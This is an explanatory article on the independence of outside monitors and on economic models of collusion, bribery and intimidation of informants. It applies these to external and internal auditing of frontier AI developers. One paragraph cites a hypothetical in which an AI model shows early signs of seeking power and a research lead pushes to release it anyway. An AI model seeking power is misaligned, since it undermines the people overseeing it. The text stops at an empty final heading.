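# Independence of outside monitors in hierarchical oversight, from inspectors to auditors of frontier AI

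## What outside monitors do and what makes them independent

Hierarchical oversight means having one person or body check another and report to a third. Factory owners rely on foremen, governments on regulators, and shareholders on managers. The party at the top does not have to watch everything itself, but it depends on whoever watches for it. Outside monitors (inspectors, external auditors, whistle-blowers, journalists) give it a second source of information about violations. Researchers in economics and accounting have long studied the subject, and newer work covers frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies largely decide what an evaluation of their models covers, who carries it out, who pays for it and what the public can read, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for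 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

### Principal, supervisor and supervised party

The simplest oversight chain has three members. The principal is the party that oversight serves, such as an owner, a regulator or the public. The supervised party does the work, and the supervisor checks on it and reports to the principal. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) lists examples ranging from government, defence department and defence contractor to restaurant owner, maître d'hôtel and waiter. The same person can hold different roles. A manager who reports on workers to shareholders is a supervisor, but he becomes the principal when he sends a foreman to check on the workers for him.

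Tirole's running example is a production engineer who samples the pieces a worker has made, counts the faulty ones and reports the number to the firm. The firm sees only that the pieces arrived, so it hires the engineer to check their quality, but it cannot easily tell when he understates the count.

The most obvious reason for the engineer to conceal what he finds is a bribe, which can benefit both sides whenever concealment is worth more to the worker than honesty is to the engineer. Tirole calls such bribes "hidden transfers" and thinks that most of them don't involve money, since cash is evidence if anyone finds it. Workers can reward a foreman by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say that they hired them for their talent. The prospect of such a job can affect a civil servant's reports even if nobody mentions it beforehand.

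Loyalty overlaps with this. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their employees and management found it very hard to learn from them what happened in the shops. Siding with employees gave the foremen a calmer workplace, but Tirole says mutual affection and respect also help sustain such coalitions.

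Threats can sway public officials just as bribes can. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both, and its threats include lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence. In one of its cases, the FARC guerrillas in Colombia began a campaign in June 2002 demanding that 463 city mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. A group seldom has to carry out a threat that succeeds, and the threat leaves no payment for an investigator to trace.

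The last kind of failure is unconscious bias, which requires neither a bargain nor fear. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals drift into serving a client's interest without noticing. In the experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), affiliation with an interested party biased people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. A large enough reward or penalty might get the truth out of a bribed supervisor, because he knows it, but penalties for lying do not deter a biased supervisor who believes his own report.

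### Four outside monitors

Principals who distrust their supervisors can bypass them by using outside monitors. Tirole mentions independent auditors, consulting firms and civil servants who move from post to post, and explains that exchanging favours takes time and repeated contact, which outsiders on short visits have had little of. An outside monitor is a person or organisation that detects violations from outside the supervisor's chain of command. The four main types have considerably different powers, which also vary with the law in each country and industry.

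| Monitor | What it can see | What it can compel | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Sites, records and staff within a legal mandate, often on a short visit | Entry and documents; under many laws also a fine or a closure | Superiors, the politicians who fund the inspectorate, and firms that complain or sue |
| External auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens | Little directly, though the auditor can refuse to sign a clean report | The client, who can end the contract, and the profession's regulator |
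| Whistle-blower | The daily work around one post, including things nobody wrote down | Nothing | The employer, colleagues, and courts that enforce confidentiality |
| Press | Public records and whatever sources bring | Nothing, though a story may push others to act | Owners, advertisers, people who sue for libel, and sources who stop talking |

Inspectors can demand documents, but they first have to know that the documents exist. The people who know this tend to be employees close to the problem, such as engineers, who have no power to demand anything. A tip from an employee may therefore help an inspectorate more than another ten visits.

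Of the four monitors, only the whistle-blower is an employee of the organisation she reports on. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. If she tells only the lead, her warning stops with him, but she can bypass him by telling the board, a regulator or a newspaper. She is then acting as an outside monitor for that one report, because it goes outside her ordinary reporting line. She has an insider's knowledge, but she is also exposed to pressure from within the organisation, and Schuett gives loyalty and fear of retaliation as reasons why people in her position stay silent.

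### Six controls over a monitor

A monitor is independent to the extent that the supervised party and its supervisors cannot influence what the monitor looks for, finds or reports. Being outside the chain of command is not enough, because six powers can still give them that influence: selecting the monitor, paying it, dismissing it, controlling its access, controlling what it publishes and offering it later employment.

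In company auditing, the first three usually lie with the client. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's troubles to organisations hiring, paying and even firing their own auditors, who ostensibly represent somebody else. Selection matters even if the client never interferes afterwards, because a company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard contract terms to make this harder for AI companies to do.

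Brundage and colleagues want auditors' fees not to depend on the result, but concede that this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. A common safeguard in other fields is to limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. They doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay within such a limit, and the arithmetic supports them, since a firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each.

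A supervised party has some control over a monitor whenever it can withdraw the monitor's access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) borrows Meredith Whittaker's idea of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's systems feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if no one censors them. Time limits can also restrict a monitor, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding very short turnarounds. A supervised party that controls publication can keep a finding from the principal without changing the finding itself. Kalkar and colleagues already see tension over publication in the scheme for embedded evaluators, outside assessors working inside the company, that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

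Later employment is probably the hardest of the six to remove in a small field. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between working for an auditor and working for the companies it audits, in either direction. But many people who understand frontier models well have worked at a developer or hold shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding equity in the company they audit. If a long cooling-off period proved too restrictive, they would let recent employees of AI companies take part as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

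Removing one form of control over a monitor may achieve little while another stays in place. Even if a government chose the auditor by lot and paid it from a levy on the industry, the developer could still end the work by closing the account the auditor uses to query the model.

### Fact, appearance and competence

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, which means that no interest has biased the auditor's judgement, from independence in appearance, which means that the auditor has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that judgement. An auditor who depends on one client for income may still report honestly, and an auditor with no visible ties may have a hidden one, such as a job lined up with the client. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of affiliations and financial stakes, to avoid "either the appearance or the reality of conflict".

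Appearance matters because it is the only part of independence that outsiders can check. If professionals are blind to their own bias, an auditor's sincere assurance that the fee made no difference is weak evidence. Contracts, invoices and employment records are better evidence, and most of the six controls leave a trace in them. But an organisation can arrange these records for show. Schuett mentions a worry in the literature on external audit that being seen to have an audit does more for an organisation's legitimacy than the substance of the audit does.

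Neither sense of independence is a measure of how good the monitor is at the job. A newspaper may owe a company nothing and be unable to read its test logs, while a contractor with access to every log may have a contract that forbids publication. The amount of access a monitor has also differs from its control over that access. A company can let a monitor see everything today and end that access tomorrow.

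Adan and colleagues judge independence a little differently, by who controls an evaluation's design and infrastructure, on what terms evaluators get resources, whether those resources are adequate, and how much autonomy results. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by national AI safety institutes, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. The published record doesn't show the Kenyans running a model themselves. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from the framework's definition of independence, which includes the ability to sustain an evaluation. But the weakness is real, because an evaluator who cannot rerun a test has to take someone else's word for the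 result.

### When two monitors miss the same things

Everything so far concerns institutional independence, which depends on who has power over whom. Two monitors are statistically independent if their mistakes are unrelated. A principal who adds a second monitor needs to know about both kinds of independence.

In a hypothetical set of 100 violations, the supervisor catches 60 and the outside monitor, working alone, would catch 50. If their misses are unrelated, the outside monitor also finds half of the 40 the supervisor missed, and together they catch 80. If the outside monitor misses everything the supervisor misses, the total stays at 60. With this supervisor, the share caught is 0.60 + 0.40 × *q*, where *q* is the fraction of the supervisor's misses that the outside monitor finds. The monitor's overall catch rate does not appear in the formula. A weaker monitor that caught only 30 violations,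 all of them among the supervisor's 40 misses, would bring the total to 90.

Institutional independence does not guarantee a high *q*. An auditor with no ties to the company may still read the same records and run the same tests as the supervisor, and one forged record will then deceive both. This partly supports the demand by Brundage and colleagues that auditors choose their own metrics instead of validating the company's, and their preference for many auditors with different methods over a few who could all fail at the same point.

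If the supervisor is corrupt, he may find his 60 violations and report none of them. The outside monitor's 50 catches all fall within those 60, so they would add nothing to an honest supervisor's reports. When the supervisor reports nothing, they are all the principal learns, provided the monitor has not been corrupted too. Overlap between two monitors is therefore much less wasteful when the danger is concealment than when it is honest error.

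### Internal audit

Internal audit is the part of an organisation that checks whether its risk management and controls work. In the standard scheme, the Three Lines Model, the first line makes the product and manages its risks, the second advises and challenges the first, and internal audit, the third line, reports on both to the board of directors. The board needs these reports because its non-executive members work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. As Schuett explains, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment.

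Schuett argued that frontier AI developers should set up an internal audit function. Judging by public information, none of them seemed to have one at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had committed in their published safety frameworks to pause if safeguards fell short. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff involved had strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors could attend the meetings, interview people and read the documents. They could also question how staff interpret test results when the people who built a model also evaluate it, and hear whistle-blowers without sensitive details leaving the company. Schuett also discussed the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, whose directors reportedly felt that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld important information from them, but he noted that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would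 have changed.

Whether internal audit counts as an outside monitor depends on who the principal is. It counts for a board that wants to know what its executives are doing, because it reports directly to the board. For the public or a regulator, the supervised party is the whole company, including the board, and the company selects, pays and can dismiss its internal auditors and decides which findings to disclose. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give credible assurance. Its independence from management is also fragile, and Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it. He treats external auditors as a necessary complement.

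Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare in-house, mixed and fully outsourced audit teams. Outsourcing eases concerns about independence but exposes more secrets, so they favour a mixed team under an internal head of audit, who can decide which specialists see what. They also note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them decide who does the assessing. An outsourced team has a different employer, but the company still chooses and pays that employer, and the report still goes to the board. If the directors keep a finding to themselves, the head of internal audit can take it further only by becoming a whistle-blower.

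## Models of collusion between supervisors and those they supervise

A supervisor who hides a finding usually gets something in return, and economists have tried to work out what would outweigh that reward. Most of their models build on Tirole's, which describes an ordinary workplace where nobody has broken a law.

### Tirole's model

In the model, a worker's output depends on how hard he works and on his conditions, such as whether his machine runs well or keeps jamming. He knows the conditions before he decides how hard to work. The principal sees only the output, so she cannot tell a hard-working man with a bad machine from an idle one with a good machine. The worker can therefore take things easy when conditions are good and blame the machine.

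The principal hires a supervisor to find out what the conditions are. Sometimes he learns nothing. At other times he gets proof, such as a maintenance log, which he can show to the principal or keep to himself. Economists call this hard evidence because he cannot fabricate it. Since the supervisor sometimes does find nothing, the principal can't assume he is hiding something when he reports nothing. The worker and the supervisor can also make a private deal about what to report, and Tirole assumes that both will keep it.

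If the proof shows that the machine was bad, the worker wants the principal to see it, because it supports his excuse. If it shows that the machine was good, he wants it hidden and will pay up to what his easy time is worth to him. He therefore has reason to offer a bribe only when the machine was good. Proof of a good machine corresponds to an inspector's proof of a violation.

Even the possibility of a bribe costs the principal money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the machine is good the worker can take it easy, which is worth 50 to him and costs her 50. In those cases the supervisor finds proof half the time, and a favour that costs the worker 1 is worth 0.8 to the supervisor. Without a supervisor the principal loses 50 each time, and with an honest one she loses 25 on average. A corruptible supervisor wants at least 40 for his proof, because the worker would offer favours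 costing as much as 50 to suppress it, and those are worth 40 to the supervisor. The principal then pays 40 half the time and loses 50 the other half, an average of 45. The corruptible supervisor therefore saves her 5 instead of 25, before his ordinary wage. If he valued favours at their full cost, he would save her nothing.

The principal can't fully recover these bonuses by cutting the supervisor's ordinary wage, because Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk, and the more his pay depends on what he happens to find, the more she has to pay him overall. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract as a compromise between giving him a reason to refuse side deals and insuring him against bad luck. It also uses his dislike of risk to justify a simpler assumption from later models, that a bribe loses part of its value as it passes between the parties.

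Alternatively, the principal can reduce the amount at stake. A worker who pretends that his machine is bad is paid for hard work he doesn't do. If the principal asks for less output from bad machines and pays less for it, the worker gains less by pretending, and she can pay the supervisor a smaller bonus. But she loses output whenever the machine really is bad. In the extreme case, she ignores the supervisor's reports altogether.

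Tirole shows that, under his assumptions, the principal can do no better than a contract that leaves no bribe worth agreeing on. Nobody in the model pays a bribe, but the possibility of bribery still costs the principal money. An organisation with no record of bribery may therefore be spending a lot to prevent it, or may have stopped relying on its supervisors.

These results depend on the evidence being hard, meaning that nobody can forge it. Cont, in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, finds that when the supervisor's signals are imperfect, the principal does better with hard evidence than with soft information, such as a supervisor's unsupported word. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, distinguishes how often an auditor looks from how accurate he is. The principal gains nothing from having a corruptible auditor look more often if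 he can only conceal evidence, but she benefits from both frequency and accuracy if he can falsify it. Frequency here means how often the auditor looks, not how often someone else checks him.

### How often an outsider must check

The following condition illustrates the idea behind Tirole's model but is not his own formula. A supervisor has proof of a violation that carries a penalty *F*, and he earns a reward *w* if he reports it. If he hides it, an outside check exposes the concealment with probability *q*. In that case the violator pays *F* and the supervisor pays a penalty *P*. The supervisor values each unit of bribe at *k*, which is below 1 if the bribe comes as favours or as cash that he has to hide.

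Concealment saves the violator *F* with probability 1 − *q*, so the most he will offer is (1 − *q*)*F*, which is worth *k*(1 − *q*)*F* to the supervisor. Accepting it costs the supervisor his reward and, on average, *qP* in penalties. The two cannot agree on a bribe when he would give up at least as much as he gets:

*w* + *qP* ≥ *k*(1 − *q*)*F*

Solving for *q* gives (*kF* − *w*)/(*P* + *kF*) as the lowest rate of successful checks that rules out a bribe. With *F* = 100, *k* = 0.8, *P* = 150 and no reward (*w* = 0), this rate is 80/230, or about 0.35.

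| Change from the starting case | Lowest *q* that rules out a bribe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Supervisor earns 20 for reporting | 0.26 |
| Violator's penalty doubles to 200 | 0.52 |
| Both penalties double | 0.35 |
| Supervisor's penalty falls to 50 | 0.62 |
| Supervisor values a bribe at half its face value | 0.25 |

Doubling the violator's penalty alone makes the problem harder, because the supervisor's silence is then worth more to him.

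All these figures assume that nobody can silence the outside monitor. If someone silences it half the time, only half the checks count, and the monitor has to check about twice as often, at a rate of 0.70 in the starting case. If someone silences it more than about 65% of the time, even checking every report is not enough. If whatever silences the supervisor always silences the monitor too, the true value of *q* is zero whenever the supervisor is silenced, however often the monitor checks. Only a reward of 80 or more would then keep the supervisor honest.

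A large reward could cost the principal little, because if the supervisor reported every violation, few people would commit one and the principal would seldom have to pay. (In Tirole's model, honesty doesn't make payments rarer, because good machines turn up regardless.) But a large reward also gives the supervisor a reason to invent violations if he can forge the evidence. Suppose outside checks expose an invented violation as often as a concealed one, with the same penalty. At the lowest *q* that rules out bribes, inventing violations becomes profitable once the reward exceeds about 32.

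The penalty can still deter violations even when the supervisor would take a bribe. In the starting case with *q* at only 0.2, the supervisor expects to lose 30 in penalties and needs a bribe of at least 37.50 to make up for it. The violator still has a one-in-five chance of paying 100. Breaking the rule therefore costs him at least 57.50 on average, so he won't do it for a gain of 50. A principal who minds the violations more than the bribes can use fewer checks than the condition requires.

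### External auditors sent at random

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who can check on a manager with an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. The best contract may combine the two, with the external auditor coming in at random.

The internal auditor supplies information for free, and the chance of an external audit makes him more expensive to bribe. If each external audit costs 50, auditing 35% of clean reports costs an average of about 17 per clean report, rather than the 50 per report it would cost to audit them all. As long as nobody can forge evidence, shareholders don't need to audit reports that include proof of a violation.

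Kofman and Lawarree also give a reason to be wary of simply raising penalties. A heavier punishment for the manager raises both the bribe he may offer and the cost of preventing collusion, much as doubling *F* does in the illustration. The greatest possible deterrence is therefore not the best policy in their model, and production stays below its ideal level even when punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free. Very light punishments don't work either, because the auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

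Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, drop the convenient assumption that an external auditor never colludes. In their model, the principal can't find an honest supervisor, so she hires a second corruptible one and sets the two against each other. If, for example, a supervisor who exposes the other's silence collects the other's penalty of 150, a violator with only 100 to lose cannot pay both of them enough to turn that down. The supervisors would do well if both took a small bribe and kept quiet, but neither can trust the other to do so. In this example the scheme fails if the violator and both supervisors can make a deal that binds all three, since concealment still saves them 100 in total.

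### Wages and bonds

A principal can also make the supervisor's job too valuable to risk losing. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), published more than a decade before Tirole's model, proposes two ways to deter corruption among enforcers. One is to pay them well enough, and watch them closely enough, that honesty becomes attractive.

An inspector who could earn 50 elsewhere is offered a bribe of 20. If he takes it, his employer has a one-in-four chance of finding out and taking away both the job and the bribe. He does at least as well by staying honest only if the job pays at least 110, which is 60 more than he could earn elsewhere. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the job has to pay 180 more. High wages are therefore a poor substitute for checking, because the necessary wage rises faster and faster as checks become rarer.

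The calculation assumes an inspector in his last year of work. Earlier in his career, he would also lose future premiums if caught, so a smaller premium is enough to deter him, and a pension he would forfeit can deter him in his final years. Becker and Stigler's bond lets the employer recover the cost of the premium. The inspector deposits 60 when he takes the job, earns interest on it, and gets it back at retirement unless the employer has caught him taking bribes. He has as much to lose as with the higher wage, but the job is no more lucrative than others, so the employer gets honesty at little extra cost. Many inspectors could not afford the deposit, though, and an employer who can keep the money by alleging misconduct has an incentive to make false accusations.

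Becker and Stigler's other method makes enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation. In the no-bribe condition, the reward for an enforcer who keeps the whole penalty is 100, and no violator will offer him more than that to stay silent. He therefore needs no outside check to keep him from taking a bribe. But he has an incentive to bring baseless cases, so the proposal would make an enforcer who loses a case pay the defendant's legal costs.

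### Pay that the violator cannot see

Another weakness of a fixed wage is that the violator can work out exactly how large a bribe has to be. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) ask whether the principal can disrupt bribe negotiations by randomly varying monitors' incentives and keeping those incentives secret from the people being investigated.

In the simplest case, a monitor who hides evidence keeps the bribe but loses her wage if the principal finds out. Wages here mean pay above what she could earn elsewhere. Suppose the chance of being found out is 0.25, a crime is worth 40 to the violator, and prosecution would cost him 100. A monitor on a wage of 160 expects to lose 40 by taking a bribe, so she wants at least 40 for it, which is all the violator gains from the crime. If the wage is fixed, the principal must pay at least 160 to deter him.

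Now suppose she pays 160 to only 40% of the monitors and nothing extra to the rest. A violator who doesn't know how much his monitor is paid can offer a bribe of 40, which every monitor will accept. Or he can offer a token bribe and run a 40% risk that the monitor refuses it and reports him, which costs him 40 on average. Either way, he gains nothing from the crime. The average wage falls from 160 to 64. The best scheme still pays 60% of monitors nothing extra but spreads the others' wages between 0 and 160, which lowers the average to about 37. Ortner and Chassang show that the saving exceeds half the wage bill whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the crime.

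They compare such schemes to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor could not tell which inspectors would refuse a small bribe.

A monitor might tell the violator what she earns. The violator would have little reason to believe her, because poorly paid monitors would also claim to be well paid in order to get a larger bribe. If she could show a payslip, though, the violator would know her pay and the scheme would no longer work. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest that the principal vary how closely she watches each monitor instead of how much each is paid. A monitor is unlikely to have a document that proves how closely she is watched. The arrangement is also less unfair, because honest monitors lose nothing from closer attention.

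Varying pay can also backfire. Monitors differ in how much they dislike lying, and violators can't see that either. If strongly reluctant monitors are more common than weakly reluctant ones, cutting some monitors' pay to raise others' makes more of them willing to take a given bribe than it makes unwilling, so equal pay is better. Varying pay is better if weakly reluctant monitors are more common, but the principal will seldom know which kind is. Some variation always helps, however, if the violator's best bribe under equal pay is no more than half the cost of prosecution.

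The principal can't tell whether a new pay scheme reduces crime by comparing the number of reports under the old and new schemes, because a rise in reports may come from more crime or from fewer bribes. It is more informative to compare monitors on different pay within the same scheme, provided that they deal with the same mix of people. Suppose monitors on low, middle and high pay report crimes in 3%, 6% and 11% of cases. The differences must come from how often they refuse bribes. If middle pay is halfway between the other two, moving a few monitors from middle pay to low and high pay in equal numbers leaves total pay unchanged and raises their average reporting rate from 6% to 7%. Ortner and Chassang prove that a small change of this kind reduces crime. After a large change, violators would adjust their bribes, so the principal has to proceed in steps and collect new data each time.

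### When the assumptions fail

Courts don't enforce bribes, so a supervisor can take the money and still report the violation, and a violator can promise a favour and not deliver it. Ortner and Chassang deal with this by having the monitor destroy the evidence in front of the violator. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that the parties can collude without a side contract, as long as the monitor expects to profit from a continuing relationship and the supervised party can credibly threaten those profits. An auditor who hopes for next year's fee is a good example.

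The no-bribe condition still applies when an auditor and client have a continuing relationship, with future profits in place of the bribe. Becker and Stigler's high wages may make an auditor compliant instead of honest if the client, not the principal, can take the post away. Ortner and Chassang's random incentives can still help when the parties make their deal before the crime, as they are more likely to do if they keep meeting.

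A violator may pay the supervisor in advance to stop looking. The supervisor then has no evidence to hide, and an outside check may show only that he missed something. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover such deals and find that the principal can ignore them if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

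The arithmetic above also assumes that the principal knows the penalties and how much a bribe is worth to the supervisor. If she knows only that *k* lies between 0.5 and 1, the necessary *q* in the starting case lies between 0.25 and 0.40, and she has to check at the higher rate to be safe. Her problem is harder still if some supervisors would refuse any bribe and she can't tell which. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that she then has to reward honest and dishonest auditors alike for refusing. If one auditor in twenty is corruptible, most of the rewards go to people who would have reported anyway, and she may do better to tolerate some bribery. Tirole's conclusion that the best contract leaves no room for bribes then no longer holds, but the principal still faces the choice he describes between paying for honesty and getting less out of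 supervision.

The most important assumption may be that the principal keeps her own promises. When the threat of a random check has deterred everyone, the check will find nothing, and she can save money by skipping it. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that outsiders would find it extremely difficult to tell whether she was following a random policy. Once supervisors suspect that she isn't, *q* is effectively zero. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that when the principal cannot commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be totally useless, and even very stiff sanctions on fraud don't help. They use this to argue for independent external auditing.

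A principal may also be dishonest. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* adds deals between principal and supervisor to the standard model, such as an agreement to hide proof that would have earned a worker a bonus. A firm may then choose to prevent both forms of collusion, only one, or neither. A principal who profits from a violation doesn't want to hear about it, and remedies that depend on her goodwill stop working because she can set the bonuses too low, confiscate the bonds of supervisors who embarrass her, and order no checks. Random checks still work if someone else decides how often they happen and she can't suppress the results.

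Rewards, bonds and secret pay do not reduce unconscious bias. External checks can still find some of what a biased supervisor missed, but the violator then faces a penalty only if one of those checks finds the violation. In the starting case, a checking rate of 0.35 was enough to rule out every bribe, but if the supervisor missed the violation, the same rate would leave the violator with an expected penalty of 35 instead of 100.

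## Models of silenced informants, captured media and corruptible monitors

The no-bribe condition assumes that outside checks happen and that the principal hears the results. But an employer can frighten the employee who would have complained, and a politician can pay the newspaper that would have printed her story. The people who check on the inspectors may take bribes too.

### Complaints that give the complainant away

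Suppose a regulator inspects a factory whenever an employee complains and never otherwise. When the inspectors arrive, the owner knows that somebody has complained, and if only one employee knew about the violation, he knows who it was. He can warn her that he will fire her if inspectors come. If she believes him and keeps quiet, no inspection follows, so he never has to carry out the threat.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model the intimidation of informants as a game between a principal, an agent who may misbehave and a monitor whose reports nobody can verify. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. These threats deter complaints more effectively when the principal's interventions closely follow the complaints, so a principal who acts on every complaint, and only on complaints, may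 not receive any. She has to weaken this link by sometimes intervening when the monitor hasn't complained, and she may also have to not act on some complaints.

In a made-up example, complaints arise in 20 of every 100 cases. The principal investigates 80% of the cases with a complaint and 30% of the others, so 16 investigations follow a complaint and 24 do not. A person under investigation can therefore infer only a 40% chance (16/40) that someone complained. If the principal investigated only after complaints, that person would be certain that someone had.

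Threats also become more expensive. Suppose that retaliating costs the accused 50, because he loses a skilled worker and risks a lawsuit. Even if his threat keeps the employee silent, an investigation follows 30% of the time. He then has to retaliate against someone who did what he wanted, or the next employee will have less reason to believe him. A threat that works therefore costs him 15 on average.

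This wastes some of the principal's effort. She carries out 40 investigations per 100 cases instead of 20, and she still leaves four complaints unanswered. If every violation leads to a complaint, the 24 investigations she opens without one find nothing. If some employees are still too frightened to complain, a few of the 24 will uncover violations they would have reported. The comparison with 20 investigations makes acting only on complaints look better than it is, because a regulator who did so might receive none.

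The ratio between the two investigation rates determines what the accused can infer, so rates of 40% and 15% would protect informants just as well with half as many investigations. A principal could start with few investigations, see whether employees begin to complain, and then raise both rates in proportion.

The 40% is an average over all cases, but an accused who knows he is guilty has more reason to expect a complaint. If guilty people attract complaints 60% of the time, a guilty person under investigation can infer an 80% chance that someone complained. This probability cannot fall below 60% under any policy that investigates complaints more often than silence. Blurring therefore hides informants least well when the accused is guilty, which is when the principal most needs them. Their main protection in these cases is that the accused is worse off if he punishes people who kept quiet.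 Informants are also safer when several people could have complained, because the suspicion is spread among them.

Having several potential witnesses can make their reports weaker evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit more than one offence and witnesses who risk retaliation. In the model, if a court adds up the accusations, convicts when the defendant probably committed at least one offence, and punishes him severely, the witnesses' reports become almost worthless and offences are frequent. An offender who fears conviction has reason not to give two people something to report, so someone who has seen one offence has grounds to think that the other potential witnesses saw nothing. That makes accusing him seem riskier, because a witness is safer when others accuse the same man.

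### Colleagues who could back a report

A whistle-blower's colleagues face a similar choice when they decide whether to back a report, ignore it or work against it. About once a decade for the past thirty years, public inquiries into Britain's National Health Service (NHS) have found that hospitals ignored warnings and punished the staff who gave them. The usual remedies are better protection for whistle-blowers and stronger incentives for managers to investigate. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) argues that both remedies overlook the colleagues, whose responses decide most cases.

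In Ercole's model, an employee reports a violation to the managers of an NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services. Each colleague has a rough idea of how serious the violation is and decides whether to support the report without knowing what the others will do. The managers uphold the report only if enough colleagues support it. Supporting it is risky because a colleague who gives evidence draws attention to her own conduct, including any corners she cut along with the rest of the ward.

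She supports the report if the violation seems more serious than a cutoff:

cutoff = [*k* + *h* + *D* × *s*/(1 − *s*)] / *B*

Here *k* is the trouble of giving evidence, *h* is the harm a colleague expects from scrutiny of her own conduct, and *D* is how much better off she is for having stayed silent if the managers reject the report. *B* is the credit she earns, per unit of seriousness, for backing a report that the managers uphold, and *s* is the share of colleagues whose support the managers require to uphold it. A colleague exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether most others consider the matter more serious than she does or less, so she treats every level of support as equally likely and puts the report's chance of being upheld at 1 − *s*.

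With *k* = 5, *h* = 20, *D* = 10, *B* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, she speaks up only if the seriousness exceeds 35. If the managers require support from 80% of colleagues, the cutoff rises to 65. If she has nothing to fear from scrutiny of her own conduct, the cutoff falls from 35 to 15.

The formula does not include what happens to the whistle-blower. Ercole concludes that employment protection, such as Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, can lead to more reports without any more of them being upheld. Greater legal liability for managers lowers the share of support they require, but only in proportion to the chance that a rejected report later comes to light.

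The absence of one variable from the formula is weak support for this conclusion. Ercole notes elsewhere in the paper that each time colleagues see a whistle-blower punished, they become less willing to support the next report. If protection prevented those punishments, it would help. The formula leaves out this effect because it describes a single case.

Ercole's main proposal is an amnesty for colleagues who support a report, modelled on competition law, where the first member of a cartel to cooperate can receive immunity. The amnesty would remove *h* from the formula. The calculation leaves out any harm from letting off a colleague who has done something seriously wrong. A milder proposal is for investigators to establish whether one person or a whole team is at fault before asking anyone for evidence, and to keep a witness's evidence separate from any inquiry into her own conduct.

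Some colleagues go beyond staying silent and build a written case against the whistle-blower. Ercole finds this easier to deter than silence, because complaints and incident reports can be traced to the people who wrote them, while silence leaves no such trail. If later exposure is likely enough and harmful enough, a colleague is better off not joining such a campaign, even if they are sure it will succeed.

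In the model, a trust can also become worse at listening even if every manager behaves reasonably. New managers inherit files that mark old reports as "unsubstantiated" without showing whether anyone investigated them. Suppose that 80% of reports are genuine in a trust with a good reporting culture and 40% in one with a bad culture, and that new managers believe their predecessors investigated half of all reports. Each "unsubstantiated" mark then multiplies the odds that the culture is good by 0.75. A manager who started at even odds would put the chance at 19% after five such marks, even if nobody had investigated any of the five reports. Ercole therefore wants named trusts to publish what they did with each report and what happened afterwards.

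None of the model's quantities come from data, because usable data on NHS trusts don't exist. Ercole shows that a plausible set of values would produce the pattern the inquiries keep finding, but other explanations might produce it too. Short managerial careers play a large part in the model, but NHS chief executives stay for three to four years on average, which is not unusual by international standards.

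### How many whistle-blowers are enough

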